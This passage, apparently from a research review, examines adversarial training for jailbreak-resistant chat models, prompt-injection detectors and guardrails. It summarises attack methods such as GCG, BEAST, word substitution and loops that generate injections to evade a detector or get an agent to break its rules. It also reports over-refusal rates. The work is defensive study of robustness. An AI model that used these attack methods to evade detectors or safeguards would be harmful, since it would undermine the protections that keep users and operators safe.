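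Training on the hardest half also caused more over-refusal. Compared with the 8B model trained on Random-Mixed, the one trained on Hard-Mixed gave 28 fewer harmful answers per 1,000 jailbreaks but refused 190 more of every 1,000 harmless lookalikes. Hard-Mixed also led to more refusals on the lookalikes in WildGuardMix, at 51.2% against 39.8% for the 8B model and 72.5% against 54.5% for the 3B. On plain harmless requests, Hard-Mixed caused fewer refusals than Random-Mixed on the 8B model and more on the 3B.

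Gupta and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the easier jailbreaks in the random half teach the model to better distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that look similar, while the hardest prompts push it towards refusing both. Errors by the judges could also contribute. If the judges wrongly label the answers to a harmless role-play prompt as harmful, the prompt gets a high score, like the mislabelled film review, and the model learns to refuse it.

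### A better trade-off or a different balance

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a lower rate is an improvement only if over-refusal doesn't rise too much. Neither mixed set is better on both measures. Gupta and colleagues conclude that choosing the hardest prompts shifts the balance towards safety.

Their figures allow a rough check of whether it does more than that. Suppose a developer has the Random and Random-Mixed versions of the 8B model and sends each incoming prompt to one of them at random. If 58% of prompts go to the Random version, attack success is 5.1%, the same as for Hard-Mixed. Over-refusal is then

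0.58 × 78.6 + 0.42 × 30.0 ≈ 58%

Hard-Mixed refuses 49%, which is about nine points better. On the 3B model, matching Hard-Mixed's attack success of 3.4% in this way gives an over-refusal of about 75%, again about nine points above Hard-Mixed's 66%.

This is some evidence that the hardest prompts improve the trade-off, but the alternative is crude. A developer training on random prompts who wanted fewer successful attacks would more likely train one model with a smaller share of harmless lookalikes, which could well do better than switching at random between two models. Gupta and colleagues tried only two proportions, no lookalikes and an equal number of them. They also trained each model with only one random seed, and a second seed might change the results by several points.

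Their tests used prompts written in advance, so they don't show how well either model would resist an attacker who adapts to it. A few more training runs could resolve the question about the trade-off on these fixed prompts. If a random selection with, say, one lookalike for every two jailbreaks brought the 8B model's attack success down to 5.1% while keeping over-refusal at 49% or less, it wouldn't be necessary to generate and judge 64 answers per prompt to find the hardest ones.

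## Experiments that generate, select and retrain over several rounds

Classifiers become much harder to attack when developers repeatedly attack them and retrain them on the resulting examples. In a large experiment by Howe and colleagues, attack success on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. It is less clear how much of such a gain comes from favouring high-loss examples. Few studies change only the selection rule and keep the rest of the loop the same, and selection played little part in the first five rounds of this experiment.

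### Sampling from a growing pool

Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. Each model was first fine-tuned on 20,000 clean examples, then went through the rounds of 1,000 examples described earlier. The researchers gave smaller models more rounds to keep computation similar across sizes. The largest Pythia model had 5 rounds, one with a billion parameters had 8, and the smallest had 60.

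The pool gains 200 attacked copies a round, so in round 10 it holds 2,000. The model trains on 800 of them, the most that the procedure allows, and 200 clean examples. Each copy gets a loss rank from 1 to 2,000, where 2,000 is the highest loss, and a recency rank from 1 to 2,000, where 2,000 is the newest. The sampling weight depends on the average of the two:

r = ½ (loss rank + recency rank)

weight = e^(0.005 r)

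The weight halves each time r increases by ln 2 / 0.005 ≈ 140 places. Because r averages the loss and recency ranks, a copy must fall about 280 places in the loss ranking to halve its weight if its recency rank stays the same. Each new round moves a copy down 200 places in the recency ranking, which adds 100 to r and multiplies the weight by e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61.

The table shows this for five copies in round 10. The last column gives a rough estimate of the chance that a copy is among the 800, assuming that the draw never repeats a copy and that a copy's loss is unrelated to its age.

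| Copy | Loss rank | Recency rank | r | Weight relative to the top copy | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest, highest loss | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | Over 99% |
| Newest, middling loss | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.08 | 98% |
| Newest, lowest loss | 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.007 | 28% |
| Oldest, highest loss | 2,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.007 | 28% |
| Oldest, lowest loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00005 | Under 1% |

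A purely random draw would give every copy a 40% chance. The rule therefore favours new copies as strongly as hard ones, and the hardest copy from the first round has less than a 40% chance of being selected. This probably limits the damage from wrong labels, because a mislabelled email's weight shrinks as newer copies arrive, even if it keeps the highest loss in the pool for many rounds.

### The fall in attack success

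Howe and colleagues obtained the figures for the first five rounds by running GCG afresh against each saved model, on examples kept out of training. The test was demanding, with 128 search steps compared with at most 64 in training. Accuracy on clean examples usually stayed the same or rose.

The ranking can't have contributed much to this result. Through round 4 the pool holds no more than 800 copies, so the model trains on all of them. In round 5 it trains on 800 out of 1,000. A random draw would have given almost the same training data up to that point. The rule leaves out more of the pool later, 60% in round 10 and 93% in round 60, but only models with fewer than a billion parameters train for that long.

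Howe and colleagues did not compare their rule with a random draw from the same pool. The closest comparison is an earlier version of the study, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024), which did not rank examples. It started with 2,000 clean examples, added 200 attacked ones in each round and trained on everything collected so far. Those models also became much more robust, so the loop improves robustness even without selection.

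Under the formula in the 2024 version, ten rounds use 31,000 training examples, counting repeats, of which 11,000 are attacked copies. Ten rounds of the later procedure use 10,000 examples, of which 6,800 are attacked copies. The reduction comes from limiting each round to 1,000 examples, and choosing those examples at random would reduce the total just as much. The two versions also used different attack strengths and amounts of clean data, so we can't tell from their results whether the ranking made the models more robust.

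### Model size and the cost of attack

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation, because each step takes more computation in a larger model. In an example from the 2024 version, a model with 17.6 million parameters was more robust after eight rounds than one with 44.7 million was after four. The smaller model had trained on 2,900 batches and the larger one on 1,250. Multiplying batches by parameters gives about 51 billion for the smaller model and 56 billion for the larger, so training the smaller one took slightly less computation. This estimate leaves out the computation used to search for attacks.

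In the later study, Howe and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needs. Before adversarial training, attacks on the Pythia spam filters succeeded about half the time when they used 0.0001% of a model's pretraining computation on each email. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, the same attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. Attackers could still raise the success rate by searching for longer, and it rose smoothly with the computation used.

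To compare the two sides, the researchers estimated the attack computation A needed to reach a 2% success rate after an amount D of adversarial training. On a plot with logarithmic axes the relation is roughly a straight line, which means that

A ∝ D^s

where s is the slope of the line. If s were 1, doubling the training would double the cost of an attack. It was below 1 for every model size they studied. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the training would raise the cost of an attack by only 41%. If the attacker's budget doubled too, attack success would rise above 2%.

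The slope shows how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides use more compute, but it doesn't show which side uses more in total. A developer runs adversarial training once, while A is the compute used to attack a single input. Howe and colleagues also found that the lines shift in the defender's favour as models grow. They suggest that attacks on sufficiently large models could eventually require more compute than defence, though this projection goes beyond the sizes they tested. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the test attack differed from the one used in training.

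### Mining for attacks that a detector misses

Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, tested a different way of using hard examples. They work at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and their system retrains a detector of prompt injections, which are inputs that try to make a language model ignore its instructions. Hard examples in this system serve as models for new attacks. Each iteration has four steps:

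1. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads five example attacks and writes a new one.
2. GPT-4o answers the new prompt, and a judge model rates the result from 1 to 10 for harm. The system drops prompts rated 1, which made up 65% of those in the first iteration.
3. In some versions, another program paraphrases the prompt, changes its spelling and punctuation or puts it in a different format.
4. The detector classifies the remaining prompts. Attacks that it misses can become examples for GPT-4o in the next iteration.

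Chen and colleagues call the last step hard-negative mining. They retrained the detector only after iterations 5 and 10, and throughout the experiment they measured how well the new prompts evaded the original detector.

Mining produced prompts that were much better at evading the original detector. Initially, the detector classified 95.9% of prompts correctly. After one iteration, its accuracy was 95.7% on plainly generated prompts, 67.4% on paraphrased ones, 58.6% when GPT-4o saw only mined examples, and 37.0% with both mining and paraphrasing. Nine more iterations lowered accuracy with both only to 31.8%.

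Training on the more evasive prompts did not produce a clearly better detector. The table gives percentage accuracy on prompts the researchers kept out of the whole process. The original detector scored 82.1%.

| How the training prompts were made | After 5 iterations | After 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 81.1 | 92.8 |
| Mined examples only | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Three original examples and two mined ones | 92.8 | 93.7 |
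| Paraphrasing without mining | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Mined examples only, with paraphrasing | 93.2 | 94.2 |

The test set has 1,000 prompts, which allows a rough estimate of the sampling error. For an accuracy p measured on n prompts, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a score of 93.6%, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points. For the difference between two detectors that both score about 93%, the 95% margin is about 2.2 points either way. All the scores in the table except 81.1 lie between 92.8 and 94.2, so the differences among them are within that margin. After five iterations, mining and plain generation differ by 12.5 points, far more than the 2.9-point margin for that comparison. All the detectors were tested on the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would give somewhat smaller margins.

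Mining beat plain generation after five iterations, but so did paraphrasing, which needs no mining. Chen and colleagues conclude that mining cuts the number of iterations by at least half, but they retrained only at iterations 5 and 10, so plain generation might have caught up by iteration 6. The margins also don't account for random variation between training runs. Plain generation went from slightly below the original detector at iteration 5 to nearly 11 points above it at iteration 10, and a second training run would help to show whether the low score was due to chance.

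The advantage over plain generation also came from an unexpected place. The original detector was right on only 70.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 93% to 98% of attacks, depending on the kind. Five iterations with mined examples raised accuracy on harmless prompts by 19.3 points, while plain generation lowered it by 6.9. On the four kinds of attack, mining added between 0.4 and 4.1 points, and plain generation changed accuracy by between −1.6 and +5.1. Mining had mostly reduced false alarms. (The table of these results gives identical rows for mining with and without step 3, although the overall scores differ, so one of the rows may be a copying error.)

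On test prompts altered with all the edits from step 3, the detector trained on mined examples was 4.0 to 6.2 points less accurate than the original at catching three of the four kinds of attack, and equally accurate on the fourth. Its accuracy on harmless prompts was much higher, at 89.7% compared with 27.6%. That is probably a good trade-off for most users, since the original detector flagged nearly three-quarters of the harmless prompts in this test. Training on mined examples made the detector more permissive, whereas selecting hard jailbreaks in Gupta and colleagues' experiment made chat models refuse more.

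Chen and colleagues suggest that their test was too easy to show the benefit of training on harder attacks. A good way to check would be to run the mining loop again on each retrained detector and compare how quickly the loop finds attacks that get past it.

### Keeping some easy examples

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing training data for a guardrail, a small model that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. Whenever a new kind of threat appears, language models write about 4,000 training records, half of them harmful. The current guardrail then judges each record eight times. A record counts as hard if the guardrail misjudges it at least once or has an average confidence of 80% or less.

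The researchers trained on all the records, on only the hard ones, and on the hard ones plus some easy ones. They did this both for requests for help with gambling and for harmful requests disguised as role-play.

| Training records | Number | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling, all | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Gambling, hard only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
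| Gambling, hard and some easy | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play, all | 4,000 | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Role-play, hard only | 1,674 | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Role-play, hard and some easy | 2,235 | 97.7% | 1.7% |

Training on the hard records alone was clearly worse than training on everything, but adding back about 600 easy ones was enough to match the full set. Ming and colleagues attribute this to the original guardrail's errors, which made the hard records lopsided within each topic. The guardrail let most gambling requests through, so most of the hard gambling records were harmful. It blocked two-thirds of harmless role-play, so most of the hard role-play records were harmless.

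The researchers therefore took more easy records from the side that the guardrail already handled well. When they took more from the other side, the guardrail flagged 8.0% of harmless gambling-related requests instead of 1.5%, even though the training set was larger. The change mattered less for role-play, where the guardrail caught 95.3% of harmful requests instead of 97.7%.

This is good evidence against discarding every easy example. It doesn't show that hard records are better than random ones, because the researchers did not train on random subsets of 2,740 or 2,235 of the 4,000 records. If many of the records are redundant, a balanced random subset of either size might also match the full set.

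### Letting the attacks change between rounds

One reason to repeat the loop is that new attacks can target the model's weaknesses as they change. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two otherwise matched runs of ten rounds. Its guard model, based on Qwen3-14B, checks an AI agent's proposed actions against written rules, which might, for example, limit transfers to $500.

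In each round, an attacker model used an archive of attack strategies to write requests meant to get the agent to break a rule. The guard then trained on the resulting violations and an equal number of permitted actions, including cases it got wrong. The archive stayed the same in one run and grew from 18 strategies to 25 in the other, where the researchers derived new strategies from the results of earlier attacks and tested them on training scenarios before adding them. Both runs started from the same guard and generated the same amount of data.

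| Guard | Violation attempts that succeeded | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Ten rounds, fixed archive | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Ten rounds, growing archive | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Most of the improvement came from ten rounds of fresh examples made with unchanged strategies. Updating the strategies cut successful attempts by a further 2.6 points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.1). On scenarios from groups absent from the training data, the difference was 1.3 points and the interval included zero. These intervals reflect only the choice of test cases, not variation between runs, because each run was done once.

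The benefit of updating the archive is also narrower than it appears in the table, which counts only blocked actions, although the guard can also ask for an action to be verified. Of the 15 attacks that only the guard trained on the growing archive blocked, the guard trained on the fixed archive had marked 13 for verification. If requests for verification count as blocks, the guard trained on the fixed archive misses one attack fewer than the other guard. Updating the archive mainly made the guard more likely to block violations it could already recognise.

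*Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender in turn on text and images. The attacker receives a reward for successful attacks, and the full system also monitors their quality. Without that monitoring, the attacker still received high rewards, but its attacks became less varied and less targeted, and training on them did little to improve the defender in later rounds. High-loss selection carries a similar risk, since the copies with the highest losses may all exploit the same weakness.

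Both experiments change which attacks the system generates, and neither measures what selection alone adds over several rounds. That would require giving two models the same pool in every round and training one on the highest-loss copies and the other on random copies.

### Counting examples, candidates and computation

A method that trains on fewer examples can still generate as many candidates or use more computation. The table lists these quantities separately for four studies.

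| Study | Copies or prompts trained on | Candidates available | Main cost before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues, round 10 | 800 | 2,000 | An attack search for each of 200 new copies |
| Chen and colleagues | Those that pass the filter | 500 generated per run | GPT-4o writes, answers and labels each prompt |
| Ming and colleagues | 2,235 or 2,740 | About 4,000 | Writing the records and judging each one 8 times |
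| Gupta and colleagues, 8B model | 1,194 | 5,000 | 64 answers per prompt |

In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, the search uses far more compute than everything else. A model with 400 million parameters trains for about 20 rounds, so in round 10 the attack is halfway along its schedule from 8 to 64 steps and runs for 36. Each step computes one gradient and tries 128 altered texts. If a forward pass counts as 1 unit and a backward pass as 2, following the researchers' approximation, one step takes 3 + 128 = 131 units. The compute for the round is roughly as follows.

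| Part of round 10 | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Search for 200 new copies | 200 × 36 × 131 | 943,000 |
| Computing the loss on the whole pool | 2,000 × 1 | 2,000 |
| Training on 1,000 examples | 1,000 × 3 | 3,000 |

Training on the whole pool and the same 200 clean examples would take 6,600 units and need no scoring. Ranking the copies and training on 800 takes 5,000, which saves 1,600 units, or less than 0.2% of the round's computation. Training on 800 randomly chosen copies would save more because it needs no scoring. The search could take much less computation, for instance if the program reuses its calculations for the unchanged part of each email. Even a fifty-fold reduction would leave the search using six times as much computation as the training. In a loop like this, the main reason to rank copies by loss would be that it gives a more robust model, but nobody measured whether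 it does.

Ming and colleagues trained on 32% fewer new gambling records and 44% fewer new role-play records, but in each case they first generated all 4,000, and judging each record eight times takes 32,000 passes through the guardrail. A typical round takes about five hours to generate the data, three to check and select it, and six to train. Each round retrains the model from the beginning on the accumulated data. If that data includes the roughly 200,000 records used for the first version, leaving out 1,300 to 1,800 new ones shortens that round's training by less than 1%. After six rounds, the reduction might reach 3% to 5%.

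Chen and colleagues could avoid generating about 2,500 prompts by stopping after five iterations instead of ten, assuming the 500 prompts per run are for one iteration. This saving is more useful because generating, answering and judging the prompts probably takes far more resources than training a small detector. But paraphrasing reached the same accuracy after five iterations, so a developer could get the same saving without mining.

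Scoring takes a lot of compute, partly because developers leave out most of the examples they score. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a trained guard model answered each prompt in its training data four times and was right all four times on 85% of the prompts. The method selects prompts that the model gets right two or three times out of four, and finding them requires generating answers to every prompt. Gupta and colleagues sampled 320,000 answers to rank their 5,000 jailbreaks.

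Kamalloo and colleagues worked with copies that took little compute to make and needed only a single forward pass to score. Their method saved training time compared with using the full pool. When each copy needs its own search, a developer can save far more by running fewer or shorter searches and training on the finished copies for several rounds.

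## Tests against automated attacks not used in training

Adversarial training protects a model best against the attack used in training. Some protection usually carries over to other attacks, but less as they differ more from that one. For example, training against one word-substitution attack gives some protection against others, but a model trained to resist hostile text at the end of a prompt may have little resistance to the same kind of text at the start. None of the text experiments that measure this transfer compares high-loss copies with random ones, so they are evidence about adversarial data augmentation in general, not about high-loss selection.

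### Distractor sentences

An early failure of transfer involved models that answer questions about a paragraph. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced an attack called AddSent, which adds a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. In a made-up example, a paragraph says the 1908 trade fair took place in Bristol, and the question asks where the fair took place. The attack might add "The 1912 book festival took place in Leeds", and a model that matches words would answer "Leeds".

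The average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. (F1 gives partial credit to answers that share words with the correct one.) The added sentences rarely misled people. In Jia and Liang's tests with crowdworkers, people's scores fell by 13.1 points, partly because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of each paragraph, so a careless mistake on any version counts. With only one version, people's scores fell by 3.4 points.

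Jia and Liang then retrained a reading model, BiDAF, on paragraphs that AddSent had altered, and it did well against AddSent. They also tested it on a modified attack that put the extra sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and took its fake answers from a different set. Wang and Bansal (2018) report in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* that the retrained model's F1 score was more than 30% lower on the modified attack.

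The retrained model had probably learned a shortcut. If the hostile sentence always comes last, ignoring the last sentence easily lowers the training loss. The model might also have learned to recognise the fake answers. Since the modified attack changed both the position and the answers, we can't tell from the result which shortcut the model used. Wang and Bansal found that retraining on more varied adversarial paragraphs made a model much more robust, which is consistent with variety making such shortcuts less useful.

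### Running the same attack again

A model can also fail against new examples from the attack it trained on. Si and colleagues, whose experiment with random seeds showed how misleading a fixed test can be, tested ordinary adversarial augmentation both on a fixed test and by running the attack afresh against each model. They report that the trained models did well on the fixed test but give no scores for it. The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, under the fresh attacks. Each trained model was tested with the same attack that made the adversarial copies in its training data.

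| Model and data | PWWS, no copies | PWWS, trained on copies | TextFooler, no copies | TextFooler, trained on copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, short film reviews (SST-2) | 14.8 | 27.2 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| BERT, long film reviews (IMDB) | 24.2 | 25.8 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| RoBERTa, short film reviews | 28.4 | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa, long film reviews | 28.1 | 24.8 | 6.4 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa, news articles | 47.5 | 67.0 | 25.5 | 44.6 |

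On film reviews, training on the copies changed accuracy by −3 to +12 points, and the trained models still misclassified most attacked reviews. Si and colleagues conclude that ordinary augmentation is ineffective against a regenerated attack. The news results don't fit that conclusion, since accuracy rose by at least 19 points under both attacks.

Accuracy also doesn't fully measure the effect of training on film reviews. It was slightly lower after training, but on long reviews PWWS had to replace an average of 49% of the words to fool the trained model, compared with 37% for the original RoBERTa model. With about half the words replaced, many of the reviews probably no longer read like the originals.

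### Transfer between word-substitution attacks

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) tests adversarial training against a wider range of attacks. It introduces a method called A2T (short for "attacking to training"), whose attack is similar to TextFooler but faster. The attack computes the gradient of the loss once and ranks the words by the gradient at their embeddings, rather than running the model again with each word removed. It uses a smaller model, DistilBERT, to check that the altered sentence stays close to the original. It tries up to 20 replacements for each word and replaces at most 10% of the words. During training, it queries the model at most 200 times per text.

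In a timing comparison, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, TextFooler with the gradient ranking took 8,760, and A2T took 5,988. The ranking roughly halved the time, and A2T's other changes cut the remaining time by about a third.

The model first trains on clean data for one pass. Before each of three further passes, the attack runs on part of the training set, and the model then trains on clean and adversarial examples with equal weight. The procedure doesn't rank the adversarial examples by loss.

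The next table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT before and after this training. Each attack was run from scratch against each model. A2T-MLM is a variant of A2T that takes replacement words from a masked language model. Yelp contains business reviews, and in SNLI, the model must identify how the meanings of two sentences are related.

| Test attack | Source of replacement words | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
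|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | Adjusted word vectors | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | Adjusted word vectors | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| A2T-MLM | Masked language model | 76.6 → 61.7 | 37.7 → 33.2 | 47.1 → 42.5 | 77.9 → 76.7 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
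| PWWS | WordNet | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO | HowNet | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa with either A2T or A2T-MLM and tested them with the four attacks from earlier papers. Attack success fell in 59 of 64 cases, a consistency the researchers emphasise, but many of the falls were small. For BERT trained with A2T, success on IMDB fell by 14 to 27 points across the four attacks. On short film reviews, it fell by 8 points for PSO and by less than 5 for the others, and on SNLI the largest fall was about 5 points.

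TextFooler is the most informative comparison because it takes its replacement words from the same kind of source as A2T. But it allows looser substitutions, and the researchers let it make up to 5,000 queries, compared with 2,000 for A2T in testing. On SNLI, A2T fooled the trained model 15.6% of the time, while TextFooler fooled it 92.2% of the time. The model had learned to withstand a few careful substitutions but was still easy to fool with looser ones. Some of TextFooler's successes probably shouldn't count, because one bad synonym in a short sentence can change the correct answer.

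Training on copies made without an attack also gave some protection. On IMDB, back-translated reviews cut A2T's success rate against BERT from 42.9% to 33.1%, and copies made with SSMBA cut it to 29.5%. Adversarial copies from A2T-MLM, which searches with a different source of words, cut it to 34.5%, so they protected BERT no better than copies made without a search. For RoBERTa, they worked better than the other copies, cutting the rate from 34.3% to 19.5%, compared with 28.9% for back-translation and 24.0% for SSMBA. The researchers did not test the back-translation and SSMBA models against TextFooler, BAE, PWWS or PSO, so some of the transfer to those attacks may also come from training on more varied text.

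*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* also includes a fixed test, made of texts that had already fooled the undefended BERT. The following table compares it with the regenerated test for TextFooler by the share of texts that the model classified correctly. For the regenerated test, the share is out of the texts that the model got right before the attack.

| Data | Undefended BERT, regenerated test | A2T-trained BERT, regenerated test | A2T-trained BERT, fixed test |
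|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 15.0 | 34.0 | 94.0 |
| Short film reviews | 8.4 | 9.4 | 57.6 |
| Yelp | 44.1 | 42.1 | 87.2 |
| SNLI | 2.5 | 7.8 | 42.0 |

The undefended model scores zero on the fixed test by design, so the defenses appear to add 42 to 94 points. On the regenerated test, the change ranges from a 2-point loss to a 19-point gain. Much of the apparent gain probably comes from retraining alone, as in the random-seed experiment by Si and colleagues.

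A2T had little effect on clean accuracy, which rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points on the three review datasets and fell by 0.1 on SNLI. Training on A2T-MLM's copies lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets, by up to 2.4 points. The researchers attribute this drop to replacement words that fit the sentence but change its meaning. The human study by Dyrmishi and colleagues supports this explanation, since people often disagreed with the expected labels on texts that masked language models had altered.

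### A new kind of hostile text, or a new position

Howe and colleagues trained models in rounds against GCG, which adds ten tokens to the end of a prompt. They then tested whether the robustness carried over to attacks that either chose the tokens by a different method or put them in a different place.

The second attack, BEAST, adds 25 tokens to the end of the text, one at a time. At each step, it tries seven next tokens for each of the seven best partial endings and keeps the best seven of the resulting 49. A small language model proposes the tokens, so the result looks more like ordinary language than GCG's. For example, GCG added "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" and other stray words to an email about a failed download, while BEAST ended a pair of conversations with text that begins "Talk to me seriously."

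Training against GCG gave strong protection against BEAST at every model size, and the protection improved with more rounds of training. BEAST is the weaker attack, so this was the easier direction for transfer. The result still rules out some simple shortcuts, because a model that had learned only to ignore exactly ten tokens, or only to ignore gibberish, should have done badly against BEAST's longer, more fluent endings.

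Transfer from a weak attack to a strong one was poorer. Howe and colleagues trained models against an attack that keeps drawing ten random tokens until the model makes an error or the budget runs out, then tested them with GCG. For small models, GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models gained less, which the researchers suspect is because they were more robust to begin with. A simple defence may be enough to lower attack success from almost 100%, but getting it below 50% may take a more sophisticated defence that models don't learn from random tokens.

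For the tests of position, GCG could insert its ten tokens 90% of the way through an email or put them at the start.

| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end | BEAST at the end | Strong protection at all sizes |
| Random tokens at the end | GCG at the end | Some protection for small models, less for large ones |
| GCG at the end | GCG 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
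| GCG at the end | GCG at the start | No size was reliably protected |

The start-of-prompt test used only one random seed because it takes much more computation. The program has to recompute almost everything for each candidate, whereas with hostile text at the end, it can reuse its calculations for the unchanged text that comes before.

The pattern may arise because models learn to treat text in a particular part of the prompt as suspicious. Small models seem to learn a rule that applies only to the very end of the prompt, while large models seem to learn a broader rule that covers the last part of it.

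Another possible explanation is that these models process a prompt from left to right, so the internal vectors for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Hostile text at the end therefore leaves the vectors for the email itself unchanged, and a model could learn to rely on those vectors and discount what follows. Hostile text placed 90% of the way through still leaves most of them unchanged. Hostile text at the start can alter the vectors for the whole email, leaving the model no unaffected ones to rely on. Testing several positions between the start and the 90% mark, and training on hostile text at the start, would help to show whether the model lacks the right training examples or this attack is inherently harder to resist.

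### Typos, synonyms and rewording in coding tasks

General-purpose perturbations are a milder test because no search looks for the edits that do most harm. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, examined how well training on one kind of perturbation protects models against another. They altered the written instructions for programming tasks in nine ways:

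| Level | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Characters | Typos, swapped characters, changes between upper and lower case |
| Words | Added synonyms, replaced synonyms, changed word endings |
| Sentences | Back-translation, rewriting in the past tense, rewriting in the future tense |

They started from about 30,000 pairs of instructions and answers and made 32 perturbed training sets, which differed in size and in the kind and share of perturbations. They fine-tuned each of six models on all 32 sets and on the clean data, which gave 198 fine-tuned models. (Two of the six are the same model at different numerical precisions.) The main test, HumanEval, used 161 Python problems. A model's score is the percentage of problems for which its program passes the tests.

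Fine-tuning on clean data brought nearly all the improvement on perturbed instructions.

| Average over six models | Clean instructions | Perturbed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1 | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 30.9 | 26.3 |
| Fine-tuning on perturbed data | 29.9 | 26.8 |

Perturbed training data raised the average score on perturbed instructions by another 0.5 points and lowered the average on clean instructions by 1.0. With 161 problems, half a point is less than one problem per model. The effect on perturbed instructions varied between models. CodeLlama-7B rose from 25.4% to 29.3% with perturbed training data, while DeepSeek-Coder fell from 45.2% to 42.4%.

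Liu and colleagues describe a larger benefit because they measure robustness by relative degradation:

(clean score − perturbed score) / clean score

The relative drop in score from clean to perturbed instructions averaged 78.2% without fine-tuning, 12.8% after fine-tuning on clean data and 8.2% after fine-tuning on perturbed data. But the drop also shrinks when a model gets worse on clean instructions. For StarCoderBase-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, it shrank from 16.0% to 12.4% with perturbed training data, even though the score on perturbed instructions fell slightly, from 17.9% to 17.7%. The drop shrank only because the score on clean instructions fell further, from 21.3% to 20.2%.

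The detailed transfer results are for StarCoderBase-1B. The table gives scores, with the kind of training data across the top.

| Test instructions | Clean | Character edits | Word edits | Sentence edits | All kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Character edits | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word edits | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
| Sentence edits | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 |

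Character edits did the most damage, and every kind of perturbed training helped at least slightly against them. Training on sentence edits helped almost as much as training on character edits. But compared with training on clean data, training on character edits lowered the score by 3.2 points on instructions with word edits and by 2.3 points on instructions with sentence edits. The model trained on word edits scored lower than the clean-trained model even on instructions with word edits (16.5% against 18.4%).

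Training on a mixture of all the perturbations gave the best score on character and word edits and the second-best on sentence edits. It lowered the score on clean instructions by 1.1 points, compared with 3.4 points for training on character edits alone and 4.2 for word edits alone. The mixture was therefore the safest of the perturbed training sets for a developer who doesn't know which perturbations to expect, though its gains over clean data were small.

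Liu and colleagues also trained models on one type of character edit at a time. On instructions with changed case, the models trained on swapped characters and on changed case both scored 16.3%, compared with 14.8% for the model trained on clean data. On instructions with typos or swapped characters, the clean-trained model did better than all three single-edit models. Most of these gaps are one to three problems, so a different set of problems could easily change the ranking of the edits.

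They recommend perturbing 50% to 70% of the training data. In that range, the score on clean instructions fell by less than five points, and relative degradation fell by up to 20 points compared with training on clean data. The trend was uneven, and the best share depended on the model. Using up to twice as much data usually helped, but tripling it brought no further gain in most models.

### Why protection fails to carry over

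A model may learn a surface cue to the attack, such as the position of the hostile text, instead of how to judge the rest of the text correctly. This could explain why the reading model failed when the distractor sentence moved, and why the small models that Howe and colleagues trained lost much of their protection when the hostile tokens moved a short distance from the end. It explains the large models less well, because their protection survived both the short move and the change to a more fluent attack. Any cue they relied on was therefore fairly general.

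Surface cues are a less natural explanation for word-substitution attacks, which spread their changes through the text and leave no obvious block for a model to ignore. Si and colleagues instead blame training data that covers too few of the possible substitutions. If a sentence has ten replaceable words with five possible substitutes each, there are 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million, counting the original words as options. The training set typically contains one or two of them.

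They tried to widen the coverage with a method called AMDA, which trains on mixtures of examples. For two texts with internal vectors xᵢ and xⱼ and labels yᵢ and yⱼ, the mixture is

x̂ = a xᵢ + (1 − a) xⱼ

ŷ = a yᵢ + (1 − a) yⱼ

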